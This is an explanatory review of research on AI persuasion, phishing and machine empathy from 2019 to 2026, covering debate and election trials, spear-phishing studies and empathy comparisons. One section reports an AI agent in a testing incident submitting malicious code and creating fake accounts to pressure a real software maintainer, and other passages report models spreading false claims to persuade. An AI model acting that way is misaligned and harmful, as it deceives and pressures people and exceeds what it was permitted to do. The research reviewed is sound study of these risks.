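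### What "ten times smaller" meant

Barnes thought persuasion was a significantly smaller threat than the standard scenarios of alignment failure, in which AI systems pursue the wrong goals and seek power. She estimated it was "maybe 10x smaller", but still large enough to be worth working on if there was something useful to do.

The factor of ten compares alignment with only those persuasion problems counted as separate from it, so it depends on where one draws the line between the two. Barnes said it might be just as reasonable to say that a quarter of the catastrophes resembling alignment failure would involve persuasion on the scale of a whole society, and that nearly all would involve some deception. If, for illustration, the chance of such a catastrophe were 10%, persuasion would account for a risk of 1% by the first way of counting and play a significant part in a risk of 2.5% by the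 second.

Both figures also measure harm to humanity's long-term future. Barnes worried that persuasive AI would help aggressive ideologies keep their followers, and that this could lead to stable authoritarianism or to groups that cannot cooperate. Emotional bonds matter in this argument mainly because they influence people's opinions. Her imagined futures include people who spend more time with AI than with other people, and companies that use guilt to keep them using it, but such harms count for little in her ranking. A danger she ranked low could still be serious for a regulator or a family doctor.

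Her advice was more practical than her estimate suggests. She wanted AI companies to forbid persuasive uses of their models, and companies later wrote their own rules on the subject. She also told them to avoid training models on simple customer feedback, because this would produce a system that told people what they wanted to hear, even if the company had no wish to persuade anyone. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o went wrong in much this way. Barnes thus rejected the intent claim as well as the capability claim.

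### Manipulation on DeepMind's lists of harms

In the same year, Kenton and colleagues (2021) at Google's AI company DeepMind brought these concerns closer to the systems that companies were building. *Alignment of Language Agents* considers systems that can only produce text, the kind that had seemed relatively harmless in 2016. It includes deception and manipulation among the things that might go wrong if designers accidentally gave such a system the wrong objective.

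Under their definition, a system manipulates a person if it bypasses their reasoning, gives them a faulty state of mind or puts them under pressure, and this causes them to respond in a way that benefits the system. The system does not have to intend this, so the definition covered the unplanned influence that the earlier agendas had left out. A chatbot that has learned to make users feel guilty for leaving could meet the definition even if nobody at the company wanted it to do this.

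*Ethical and social risks of harm from language models* (Weidinger et al., 2021) sorted 21 risks into six groups. One group covered how people interact with conversational systems. People may rely too much on a system that seems human, or trust it with private information that someone can then exploit. The paper listed fraud and targeted manipulation separately, under malicious uses. Human-like chatbots were therefore on a major laboratory's list of dangers about a year before ChatGPT was released. But listing these risks did not guarantee research on them, and they had to compete for attention with bias, toxic language, privacy leaks and false information.

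### The reasons researchers gave

None of these researchers cited the capability claim among their reasons for ranking persuasion low. Barnes's evolutionary argument comes closest, but it is about how hard people are to persuade, and it applies equally to persuasion by a human stranger or by a machine.

The most important reason for ranking persuasion low was that another risk looked worse. Barnes wrote that "most potential threats are just distractions from the real biggest problems". If a machine capable of superhuman planning was only a few years behind a persuasive one, manipulation would soon be only one of its abilities. She also expected that protecting people from manipulative systems would require progress on alignment, so a researcher who worked on alignment could reasonably feel they were already helping. The weakness of this reasoning is that a whole field can end up relying on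 a solution that does not exist yet.

Barnes and Kokotajlo were also wary because the subject was fashionable. Barnes thought that past fears for public reasoning had usually been wrong and that social media probably had not increased polarisation, so she asked for stronger evidence than usual. Kokotajlo doubted that safety researchers could do much, and noted that many others were already warning about filter bubbles and recommendation algorithms. These are sensible considerations for a small field deciding where to put its effort, but they apply much more to news feeds and propaganda than to AI companions, which far fewer people were warning about.

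A handful of authors may not be representative, since people who thought machine persuasion was impossible were unlikely to write long essays about it. But in his newsletter Import AI (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark recalls that a few years earlier "lots of people" in AI safety had abstract worries about sycophantic systems and about "persuasive capabilities in excess of humans". This is one insider's memory, written after the worries had come true, but it fits the documents.

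"Abstract" fairly describes the work of this period. In 2021, Barnes's open questions still included how persuasive the best humans are, and whether an opinion from an AI persona sways people as much as the same opinion from a friend. Nass and Fogg came close to testing the second question in 1996 with their desert survival task, but they did not include a human teammate for comparison. They could have added one without needing a language model.

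## Persuasion and social engineering are measured, 2019 to 2026

In 2021 nobody knew whether machines could persuade people as well as humans could, because hardly anyone had tested both on the same task. Researchers ran that comparison many times over the next five years. By 2026 the best models changed people's minds more than champion debaters did, at least in text conversations between strangers, so the capability claim is false for that kind of persuasion. It is much less clear how much these models change minds outside experiments.

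### How researchers measure persuasion

In most of the trials, participants first rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assign some of them to talk to a chatbot that argues for the statement. The rest form a control group, which often chats with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again.

Suppose both groups start at an average of 40, and after the conversations the first group averages 52 and the control group 43. The effect is 52 − 43 = 9 percentage points. The first group rose by 12 points, but 3 of those are attributed to drift because the control group rose by that much without any argument. If the averages a month later are 47 and 43.5, the remaining effect is 3.5 points, or 39% of the original.

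A 9-point effect is an average shift, so everyone may have moved a little, or a few people a lot. It does not mean that 9% of people switched sides. Some researchers report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers are spread. If the standard deviation is 25 points, a 9-point effect is 0.36 standard deviations.

To compare a machine with people, researchers add a group whose conversation partner is human. The result depends heavily on which humans they choose and how hard those humans try. To find out whether the machine also manipulated anyone, researchers must at least check whether what it wrote was true.

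### The first comparisons

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Persuasion for Good*, paired online workers and asked one of each pair to persuade the other to give part of their pay to the charity Save the Children. They collected 1,017 conversations and labelled the tactics in 300 of them, such as telling a personal story or asking for a small sum first. They intended the conversations as material for building a machine that could also persuade people. Frey and Osborne had called persuasion a bottleneck six years earlier, but these researchers treated it as an ordinary engineering problem.

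Early AI systems were on average no more persuasive than people, and those that faced professional debaters could not match them, according to the review of earlier work in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026).

By 2024 language models could sustain an argument. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked about 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 then argued against it for three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was still there two months later. *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*, a paper on medical chatbots, points out that the drop lasted even among the most committed believers. The trial had no human arguing the same case, so it didn't show whether a person could have done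 the same.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with human debaters. In the study, 900 people took part in ten-minute debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued a randomly assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent also received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

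GPT-4 with this personal information raised the odds that people would agree more with their opponent by 81%, compared with a human opponent who had no such information. Odds of 1.81 to 1 mean that GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64% (1.81 ÷ 2.81) of the debates where it and the human were not equally persuasive. Without the information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22%, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Human opponents who received the information did no better than those who didn't.

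The paper originally concluded that personal data gave GPT-4 an edge over GPT-4 without it. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in *Author Correction* that this comparison had contained a calculation error and was not statistically significant (P = 0.07). The trial still shows that GPT-4 with personal data beat ordinary people in a debate, but it can't show that the data was the reason.

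The human opponents in that trial were other participants with no special incentive to win. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid human persuaders for succeeding. In the first version of this study, led by Philipp Schoenegger, people took a quiz while either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them to a particular answer. They went along with the model about 68% of the time and with the human about 60%. The model was also more persuasive when assigned a wrong answer. Unlike a debate about school uniforms, this design can measure harm because quiz questions have right answers.

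At the end of 2025, the published evidence as a whole still suggested that models and humans were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found a negligible average difference of 0.02 standard deviations. But results varied widely between studies. The model, the topic and the design of the conversation together explained about 82% of that variation, although the number of studies was small. The average is a poor guide to how persuasive newer models are in conversation, because it also includes older models writing single messages.

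### What makes a model persuasive

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, helped run the largest of these experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations averaged nine minutes. The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the person to see what each contributed.

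| Change | Added effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.5 |
| Sending the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| A model ten times larger in scale | 1.6 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after it has learned to predict text. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, but they differed in persuasiveness by more than the 3.2 points researchers estimated a model would gain from being trained with a hundred times as much computing power. Size was therefore one of the weaker causes of persuasiveness, though some people had feared that persuasiveness would simply grow with it.

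The drafting method in the table closely resembles one Barnes described in 2021, when she calculated how little it would cost a developer to pay people to chat and then ask them what they believed. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted a set of replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone can download such a model, so a large company's rules about persuasion would not stop someone from using it for propaganda.

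The number of factual claims best explains most of these gains. When instructed to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Instructions to use moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. So did instructions to use deep canvassing, in which canvassers listen to people and trade personal experiences before making their case.

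This result fits poorly with the view of the economists Frey and Osborne, who had classed persuasion as social intelligence, along with noticing how other people react. The trials suggest that a machine can shift a stranger's political opinion a fair amount by quickly supplying many relevant claims. The result also differs from Barnes's guess that standard tactics and a show of empathy would matter more than careful argument.

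PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes a separate trial that kept the facts the same and changed only how the chatbot presented them. People moved 2.5 to 4 points towards the opposing view, and the results contradicted decades of theory about presentation.

### Personal data and false claims

Hackenburg's team tried three ways of giving models information about the user, and none added as much as one point. This surprised many people who had worried about "microtargeting", or tailoring political messages to individuals. By contrast, the earlier paper *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) reports that messages ChatGPT had tailored to people's psychological traits were effective in marketing, politics and health. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes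 the evidence as conflicting.

The results may conflict because some studies tested single messages and others tested conversations. A single message has to be written without hearing what the reader cares about, so information about the reader's personality could help a lot. In a conversation people volunteer their objections, and a model can answer those without data on their age or party. None of the trials gave a model months of someone's private messages, the sort of data a companion chatbot would have.

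Many of the factual claims the models relied on were false. Fact-checking in the same 2025 experiments rated 81% of their claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts and evidence. By the study's estimate, a model set up for maximum persuasion would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.5 points, but about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

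The false claims do not seem to cause the persuasion. One model was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make information up. A model that has to produce 25 facts in nine minutes probably runs short of true ones. The person on the other end still finishes the conversation believing false things.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether truth gives a persuader any advantage. In the study, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. Models permitted to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards. But large changes of mind were more common when the model argued against the theory, and a later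 correction reversed the increase in belief. Instructing the models to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused almost every time.

This is among the clearest evidence of machine manipulation, because the models used deception to create false beliefs. It also shows that developers can prevent much of it with little effort, if they want to. Someone running their own copy of an open model has no such safeguard.

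Many people first worried about AI persuasion because of elections. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments run before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. More than 2,300 Americans rated Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, then talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported one of them. People whose chatbot supported the candidate they opposed moved towards that candidate by roughly two to four points out of 100. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. The American effect was much smaller than the 10 points typical of policy issues, probably because most Americans had firm opinions of both candidates by late summer of 2024, but it was larger than the usual effect of a video advert.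 The chatbots also made false claims, and Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that those supporting right-leaning candidates made more of them.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations, and tried to give the humans every advantage. This answered an objection sceptics could still make in 2025, that AI had only beaten amateurs. The researchers held a tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They hired 19 professional canvassers as well, half of whom had held around 10,000 or more conversations in their careers.

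| Human persuaders | Effect, in percentage points | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote more and cited more facts, but their persuasiveness didn't improve by a statistically significant amount. The researchers estimated that none of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments was as persuasive as the AI was on average.

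The gap did close when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under the limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it tied exactly with the coached debaters.

Limiting length and speed is also a good answer to Fogg's old objection to such comparisons, because it isolates one of the many differences between the persuaders. It suggests that the machines had no special insight into people. They did not need any, because deployed chatbots do not have to wait 92 seconds before replying.

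The participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

These results do not rule out a modest version of the capability claim. All the conversations took place in text, between strangers, so the trials did not test a persuader who can see the other person's face. Experienced salespeople or negotiators might do better than debaters, and no participant could have given the AI the authority of a friend or their own doctor.

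### From opinions to signatures and donations

Charities and fraudsters need people to act, and changing people's opinions does not guarantee that they will. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. Participants who agreed had to enter their name and email address on another website. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

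How much a version of the AI changed opinions was almost unrelated to how well it won signatures, with a correlation of 0.05 between the two effects across 15 combinations of model and instructions. An instruction to provide information about the issue was effective at changing opinions but had the smallest effect on signatures, at 16.2 points. The largest effect on signatures, 23.7 points, came from a model free to combine all the tactics, including getting people to plan exactly when they would act and asking for something small first. The models mostly changed the opinions of people who disagreed, but won signatures mainly from people who were already sympathetic.

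This gives less reason to treat the larger trials as a guide to behaviour, since nearly all of them measured opinions. It also means the factual style that wins debates may not be the one to worry about in a scam.

In their contest with the canvassers, Hackenburg's team also measured whether people would act. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, which the team chose because the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for it. People who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more than the control group. Save the Children was also the charity in the 2019 conversations, in which researchers had people ask for donations so that a machine might later learn how.

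The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations about policy. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month, so most of that remainder also seems to disappear later. For the long run, these results mostly support Barnes's doubts about short talks with strangers.

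### What happens when nobody pays people to listen

Nearly all of these participants were paid to take part. In ordinary life people can close the chat window, and David Rand, who worked on the election experiments, said in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that it is hard to get them to engage at all. The research is also narrow. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* notes that most of it concerns public policy and people in the United States and Britain.

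*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports the best test so far of more natural use. For eight weeks, 3,160 people had access to a chatbot. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The others had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. The hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

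Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since chatbots can't force their users into a debate. This is convincing for elections, but the small effect in this trial depends on both how well the chatbot argued and how often it had the chance. Users who mostly wanted help with recipes and spreadsheets may have met very few arguments. A companion chatbot would have many more chances, because people bring it the same personal troubles night after night. Barnes's threshold for a persuasive companion also required an emotional bond, which this trial did not try to create.

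The American midterm elections of 2026 were a rougher test. A few campaigns used AI to text voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) cites one campaign that got replies from only 1.7% of the voters it contacted. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, or 170 to 340 of every 100,000 voters contacted. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated adverts and did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weaker evidence, because adverts are not conversations and nobody knows how the party would have done without them.

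Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign adverts, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, quotes an estimate that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, against $100 with traditional methods. The saving is limited because most of the money goes on reaching people, even though the software costs almost nothing to run.

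Warnings seem to help as well. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 people in Britain talked to a chatbot that had been told to argue for a policy and hide its aim. Some first saw a card that quoted those instructions, including which side the chatbot would take and what method it would use. Disclosing the intent made the chatbot less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that even a small amount of teaching offers some protection. Both results are more encouraging than Fogg's flattery experiment. Political argument may be easier to resist than praise, because people who know that someone wants their vote can look for counterarguments.

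### Phishing and fraud

A thief needs only a few victims, so a reply rate of 1.7%, which is poor for a political campaign, would be very good for a thief. The limits that make mass political persuasion hard therefore protect people much less against social engineering.

Brundage and colleagues predicted in 2018 that AI would remove the labour of writing a separate phishing email for every victim. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 101 volunteers. Of those who received a generic phishing email, 12% clicked on a link. The rate was 54% for emails that human experts wrote for particular people, and the same for emails from an AI system that researched its targets online and wrote to them without human help. When a person checked and improved the AI's work, the rate was 56%.

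With about 25 people in each group, the true rate behind an observed 54% could be anywhere from the mid-30s to the mid-70s, so the trial can't establish that AI and the experts were equally good. It does show that both were far better than the generic email. Clicking a link is also only the first step in a theft. Still, AI only has to come close to an expert's performance to change the economics of fraud.

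Fraud statistics are consistent with this prediction but don't confirm it. Americans reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center for 2024, a third more than for 2023. That total includes many kinds of internet crime that don't need AI, and it leaves out victims who never complained. Nobody can say how much of the increase would have happened without AI, because there is no control group to compare against.

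### A model that put pressure on a software maintainer

In all of these trials, a person had told the machine whom to persuade and what to persuade them of. In July 2026 a model tried social engineering on a real person without any such instruction. UK AISI was testing how well AI agents could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network in a hacking exercise. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems. Its *Incident Report*, published a week later, found that in 10 of 122 runs an agent had acted against real people and organisations on the open internet.

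Nine of those runs involved Claude Mythos 5, which AISI tested in 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, as UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) recounts. No harm resulted. The institute had left internet access on and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off, so the incident is weak evidence of how often a public product would do this. It also doesn't show whether the model was good at it.

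AISI's researchers then repeated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's written reasoning often treated its targets as part of the exercise, on invalid grounds. The model frequently attacked even in versions where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour to a lesser degree.

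The fake accounts were social engineering by any ordinary definition, since their purpose was to pressure someone into giving access. But AISI's staff had only wanted a piece of data from a simulated network. Under Fogg's definition this would not count as persuasion, because neither the designers nor the users of the model meant to influence the maintainer.

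## Machine empathy is measured and the belief changes, 2022 to 2026

Some researchers tested whether machines could change a stranger's mind, and others tested whether machines could make a stranger feel cared for. In Blease and colleagues' 2018 survey, family doctors were more confident that technology would fail at the second task than at diagnosis. By 2026, raters usually scored language models above professionals for empathy in short written replies, so the claim that machines could not show empathy had failed for that narrow kind. Much of the argument is now about whether machine empathy is real, and whether that matters to the person receiving it.

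### Written replies from doctors and crisis volunteers

The best-known comparison, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (2023), appeared within five months of ChatGPT's release. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues took 195 questions that verified physicians had answered on a Reddit medical forum and put them to ChatGPT. Three health professionals judged each pair of answers without knowing who had written which. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of 585 judgements and rated 45.1% of its answers as empathetic or very empathetic, against 4.6% of the physicians'.

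The physicians were volunteers answering strangers, and their answers averaged 52 words, compared with 211 for ChatGPT's. When one person had splashed bleach in an eye, the physician replied that it sounded as if they would be fine, told them to flush the eye and gave the number for Poison Control. ChatGPT's answer opened with sympathy, then explained how to rinse the eye and when to see a doctor. The judges gave the physician's answer 2.33 out of 5 for empathy and ChatGPT's 4.67. Length explains some of the gap, but even against the longest quarter of the physicians' answers, the judges preferred ChatGPT's 62% of the time. The judges were also co-authors of the paper, which is a bigger weakness.

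Later studies used other judges and got similar results. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, showed 65 of the same exchanges to 1,454 members of the public, who also found ChatGPT more empathic. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 64 patients rated GPT-4's answers 4.18 out of 5 for empathy and expert physicians' answers 2.70. One of the review's eight studies of empathy found no significant difference.

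Crisis-line volunteers are a harder test than doctors, who have other things to do besides comforting people. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) examined how GPT-4 and five volunteers from a Toronto helpline replied to ten short accounts of good and bad experiences. The 247 people who compared the replies rated GPT-4's 4.08 out of 5 for compassion and the volunteers' 3.47. GPT-4's lead was larger for bad experiences.

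Five volunteers are too few to represent a profession, and these five had trained to help people by telephone. The written task may have missed much of their skill, because ordinary online workers, chosen as the best five of ten, did as well as the volunteers. Nobody in the study was in distress, and the raters read replies to someone else's story.

The models succeeded in a fairly mundane way, by using a formula that people like. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* compared 3,265 replies from six models with 1,290 from people, and found that 83% to 90% of the models' replies followed one template, a sequence of moves such as validating the person's feelings and paraphrasing what they said. Human replies varied more. In an interview with the Association for Psychological Science, the psychologist Mark Thornton compared this to averaging many people's guesses of a cow's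 weight. The average beats most individual guesses because their errors cancel out. In the same way, a model trained on billions of words of human consolation avoids the clumsiness of any one consoler. But people who like the formula in a single reply may tire of it after many replies. Bickmore's users, for example, had gradually stopped talking to his scripted exercise coaches.

### Tests of emotional intelligence

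A kind reply can come from a formula, so it doesn't show whether a model can work out what someone feels. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five tests that psychologists use on people. In one item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. In others, the test-taker chooses the best way to handle a situation, such as a dismissed colleague bursting into tears ten minutes before a meeting. The models averaged 81% on the tests, where people had averaged 56%.

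The main weakness is the figure for human performance, which Schlegel and her colleagues took from the studies that first validated the tests. Some of those studies used one or two hundred undergraduates, so the models were not compared with a matched group of adults. The questions for some of the tests were also public and may have been in the models' training data. Memorisation is a less likely explanation after a second experiment, in which GPT-4 wrote new versions of all five tests and 467 people found them about as difficult as the originals.

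These multiple-choice questions describe tidy written situations, with no face or voice to read, but they test something close to the social perceptiveness that Frey and Osborne had counted as part of a bottleneck to automation. Knowing how to calm a frightened person with words also helps someone frighten them more, so the result matters for manipulation as much as for care.

### What a label does to the same words

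In most of the early comparisons, the judges did not know that a machine had written half of what they read, whereas chatbot users normally know they are talking to a machine. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak tested the effect of this knowledge in *AI can help people feel heard* (2024). Participants described a complicated situation in their own lives and received a reply from a person or an AI, sometimes labeled with the wrong source. They felt more heard when an AI had written the reply, but less heard when they believed an AI had written it. When the labels were accurate, the two effects roughly cancelled out.

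Ruben and her colleagues used the same design with the doctors' answers, so readers can compare the two effects. The table gives average empathy ratings out of 5.

| What participants believed | ChatGPT's answers | Physicians' answers |
|---|---|---|
| A physician wrote it | 3.65 | 2.58 |
| A chatbot wrote it | 3.30 | 2.33 |

People rated an answer about 0.3 points lower when they believed a chatbot had written it, whoever had really written it. ChatGPT's wording raised ratings by about a full point, so its answers still scored higher when people knew where they came from. Ovsyannikova and her colleagues found a larger penalty. Labeling the source of each answer reduced the model's lead over the crisis volunteers from 0.83 points to 0.38.

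In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the label by having an AI write every reply and telling some participants that a person had written theirs. Across nine studies with 6,282 people, participants found the replies labeled as human more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The effect appeared with different models, reply lengths and response delays. People who suspected that their human correspondent had used AI also felt less empathy in the reply.

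In the first of these experiments, the effect was 0.34 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, then about 60% of the time, someone who believes a person replied will give a higher rating than someone who believes an AI did. If the label made no difference, the figure would be 50%. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the experiment with 272 people and a newer model, and found an effect of 0.47. Even so, people who believed they were reading an AI's reply gave it more than 8 out of 10 for empathy. The AI label lowered a high score slightly, and a reduction of that size would not stop many people from becoming attached.

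*It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that the AI label carried almost no penalty for replies that showed understanding, but did carry one for replies that claimed to share the person's feelings or to care about them. Rubin, Arnon and colleagues had predicted roughly this in 2024, when they argued that a chatbot's sympathy would mean less because the chatbot gives up nothing to offer it.

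Nobody has shown whether the effect lasts. These experiments record a reaction to one or a few replies in a single sitting. Wakslak told reporters that "these effects may change", according to Labroots (2024). Zhao's result suggests that the public had not got used to machine sympathy by late 2025, but Zhao tested new people rather than following the same ones over time. Someone who has confided in a chatbot every night for six months may have stopped noticing the label, or may react to it more strongly.

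People also prefer human empathy when they can choose it. In the four studies in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose between a deck of cards marked "human" and one marked "AI", then received a genuine reply from the source they picked. They chose humans more often, but rated the AI's replies higher when they picked the AI. The AI's ratings may be slightly inflated, since they come only from occasions when someone wanted to hear from it. In Rubin and colleagues' experiments, some participants chose to wait for a person to read their story, even though they would get no reply.

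This preference protects people only if they have somebody to turn to. Participants in the experiments could reach a human at the press of a button, but a lonely person at two in the morning can't. The label effect also gives companies a reason to let users forget they are talking to an AI, which disclosure laws try to prevent. The Harvard institute warns business leaders that openness about AI may threaten engagement.

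### Therabot and its waiting list

Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, tested whether a chatbot could help people get better, rather than just feel heard for a minute. Dartmouth College researchers had built the chatbot, Therabot, for people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. The study team recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms, gave 106 of them unlimited access to Therabot for four weeks, and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

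Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that after eight weeks, symptoms had fallen by 51% on average among users with depression and by 31% among those with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image had fallen by 19% in the group at risk of eating disorders. Users spent about six hours with the program, and nearly three quarters of them were getting no other treatment.

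Depression often lifts without treatment, so the 51% includes some recovery that Therabot did not cause. Comparing users with the waiting list removes that part, and Therabot users still improved more. But people on a waiting list get no attention and know they are not getting the treatment. Some of Therabot's advantage may therefore come from users expecting to improve, or from writing about their feelings every day, which they could also do in a diary. Bickmore and Picard had used a better comparison twenty years earlier, when they gave one group the exercise coach Laura and another the same coach without her warmth.

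The trial had no human therapists either, so patients' bond with Therabot had to be compared with scores from other studies. Patients reported a therapeutic alliance, the kind of bond that Bickmore and Picard had measured with Laura, at about the level that patients report with human therapists. This is still striking because they knew they were using software. They often started conversations themselves and used Therabot more at difficult times, such as late at night.

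Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, said he had not expected people to "almost treat the software like a friend". This surprised him nearly sixty years after Weizenbaum described his secretary's attachment to ELIZA. Jacobson's laboratory had worked on Therabot since 2019, so he evidently believed that software could help patients. One remark proves little about a profession, but it suggests that someone can be confident that software can treat patients and still doubt that they will bond with it.

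Jacobson took the bond as a good sign, and in a treatment it may be. But as with Laura, a strong alliance does not rule out emotional dependence. The researchers checked the conversations and stood ready to intervene if someone was in danger. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) quotes Heinz and his colleagues as saying that commercial companions, by contrast, "can be highly engaging" although nobody has trained or evaluated them to treat clinical symptoms.

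### Whether simulated empathy is enough

Some philosophers and psychologists think these results leave out what matters about empathy. In 2022 Carlos Montemayor, Jodi Halpern and Abrol Fairweather argued that AI cannot replace human empathy in health care. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) sets out the reasoning they share with several others, which is that patients must perceive that their caregiver understands and respects their experience, and wants to help because their wellbeing matters in itself. Some writers add that patients must sense real feelings in response to their suffering to get the documented medical benefits of empathy. The psychologist Anat Perry made a similar argument in 2023, pointing out that people value an AI's sympathetic words until they learn that an AI wrote them.

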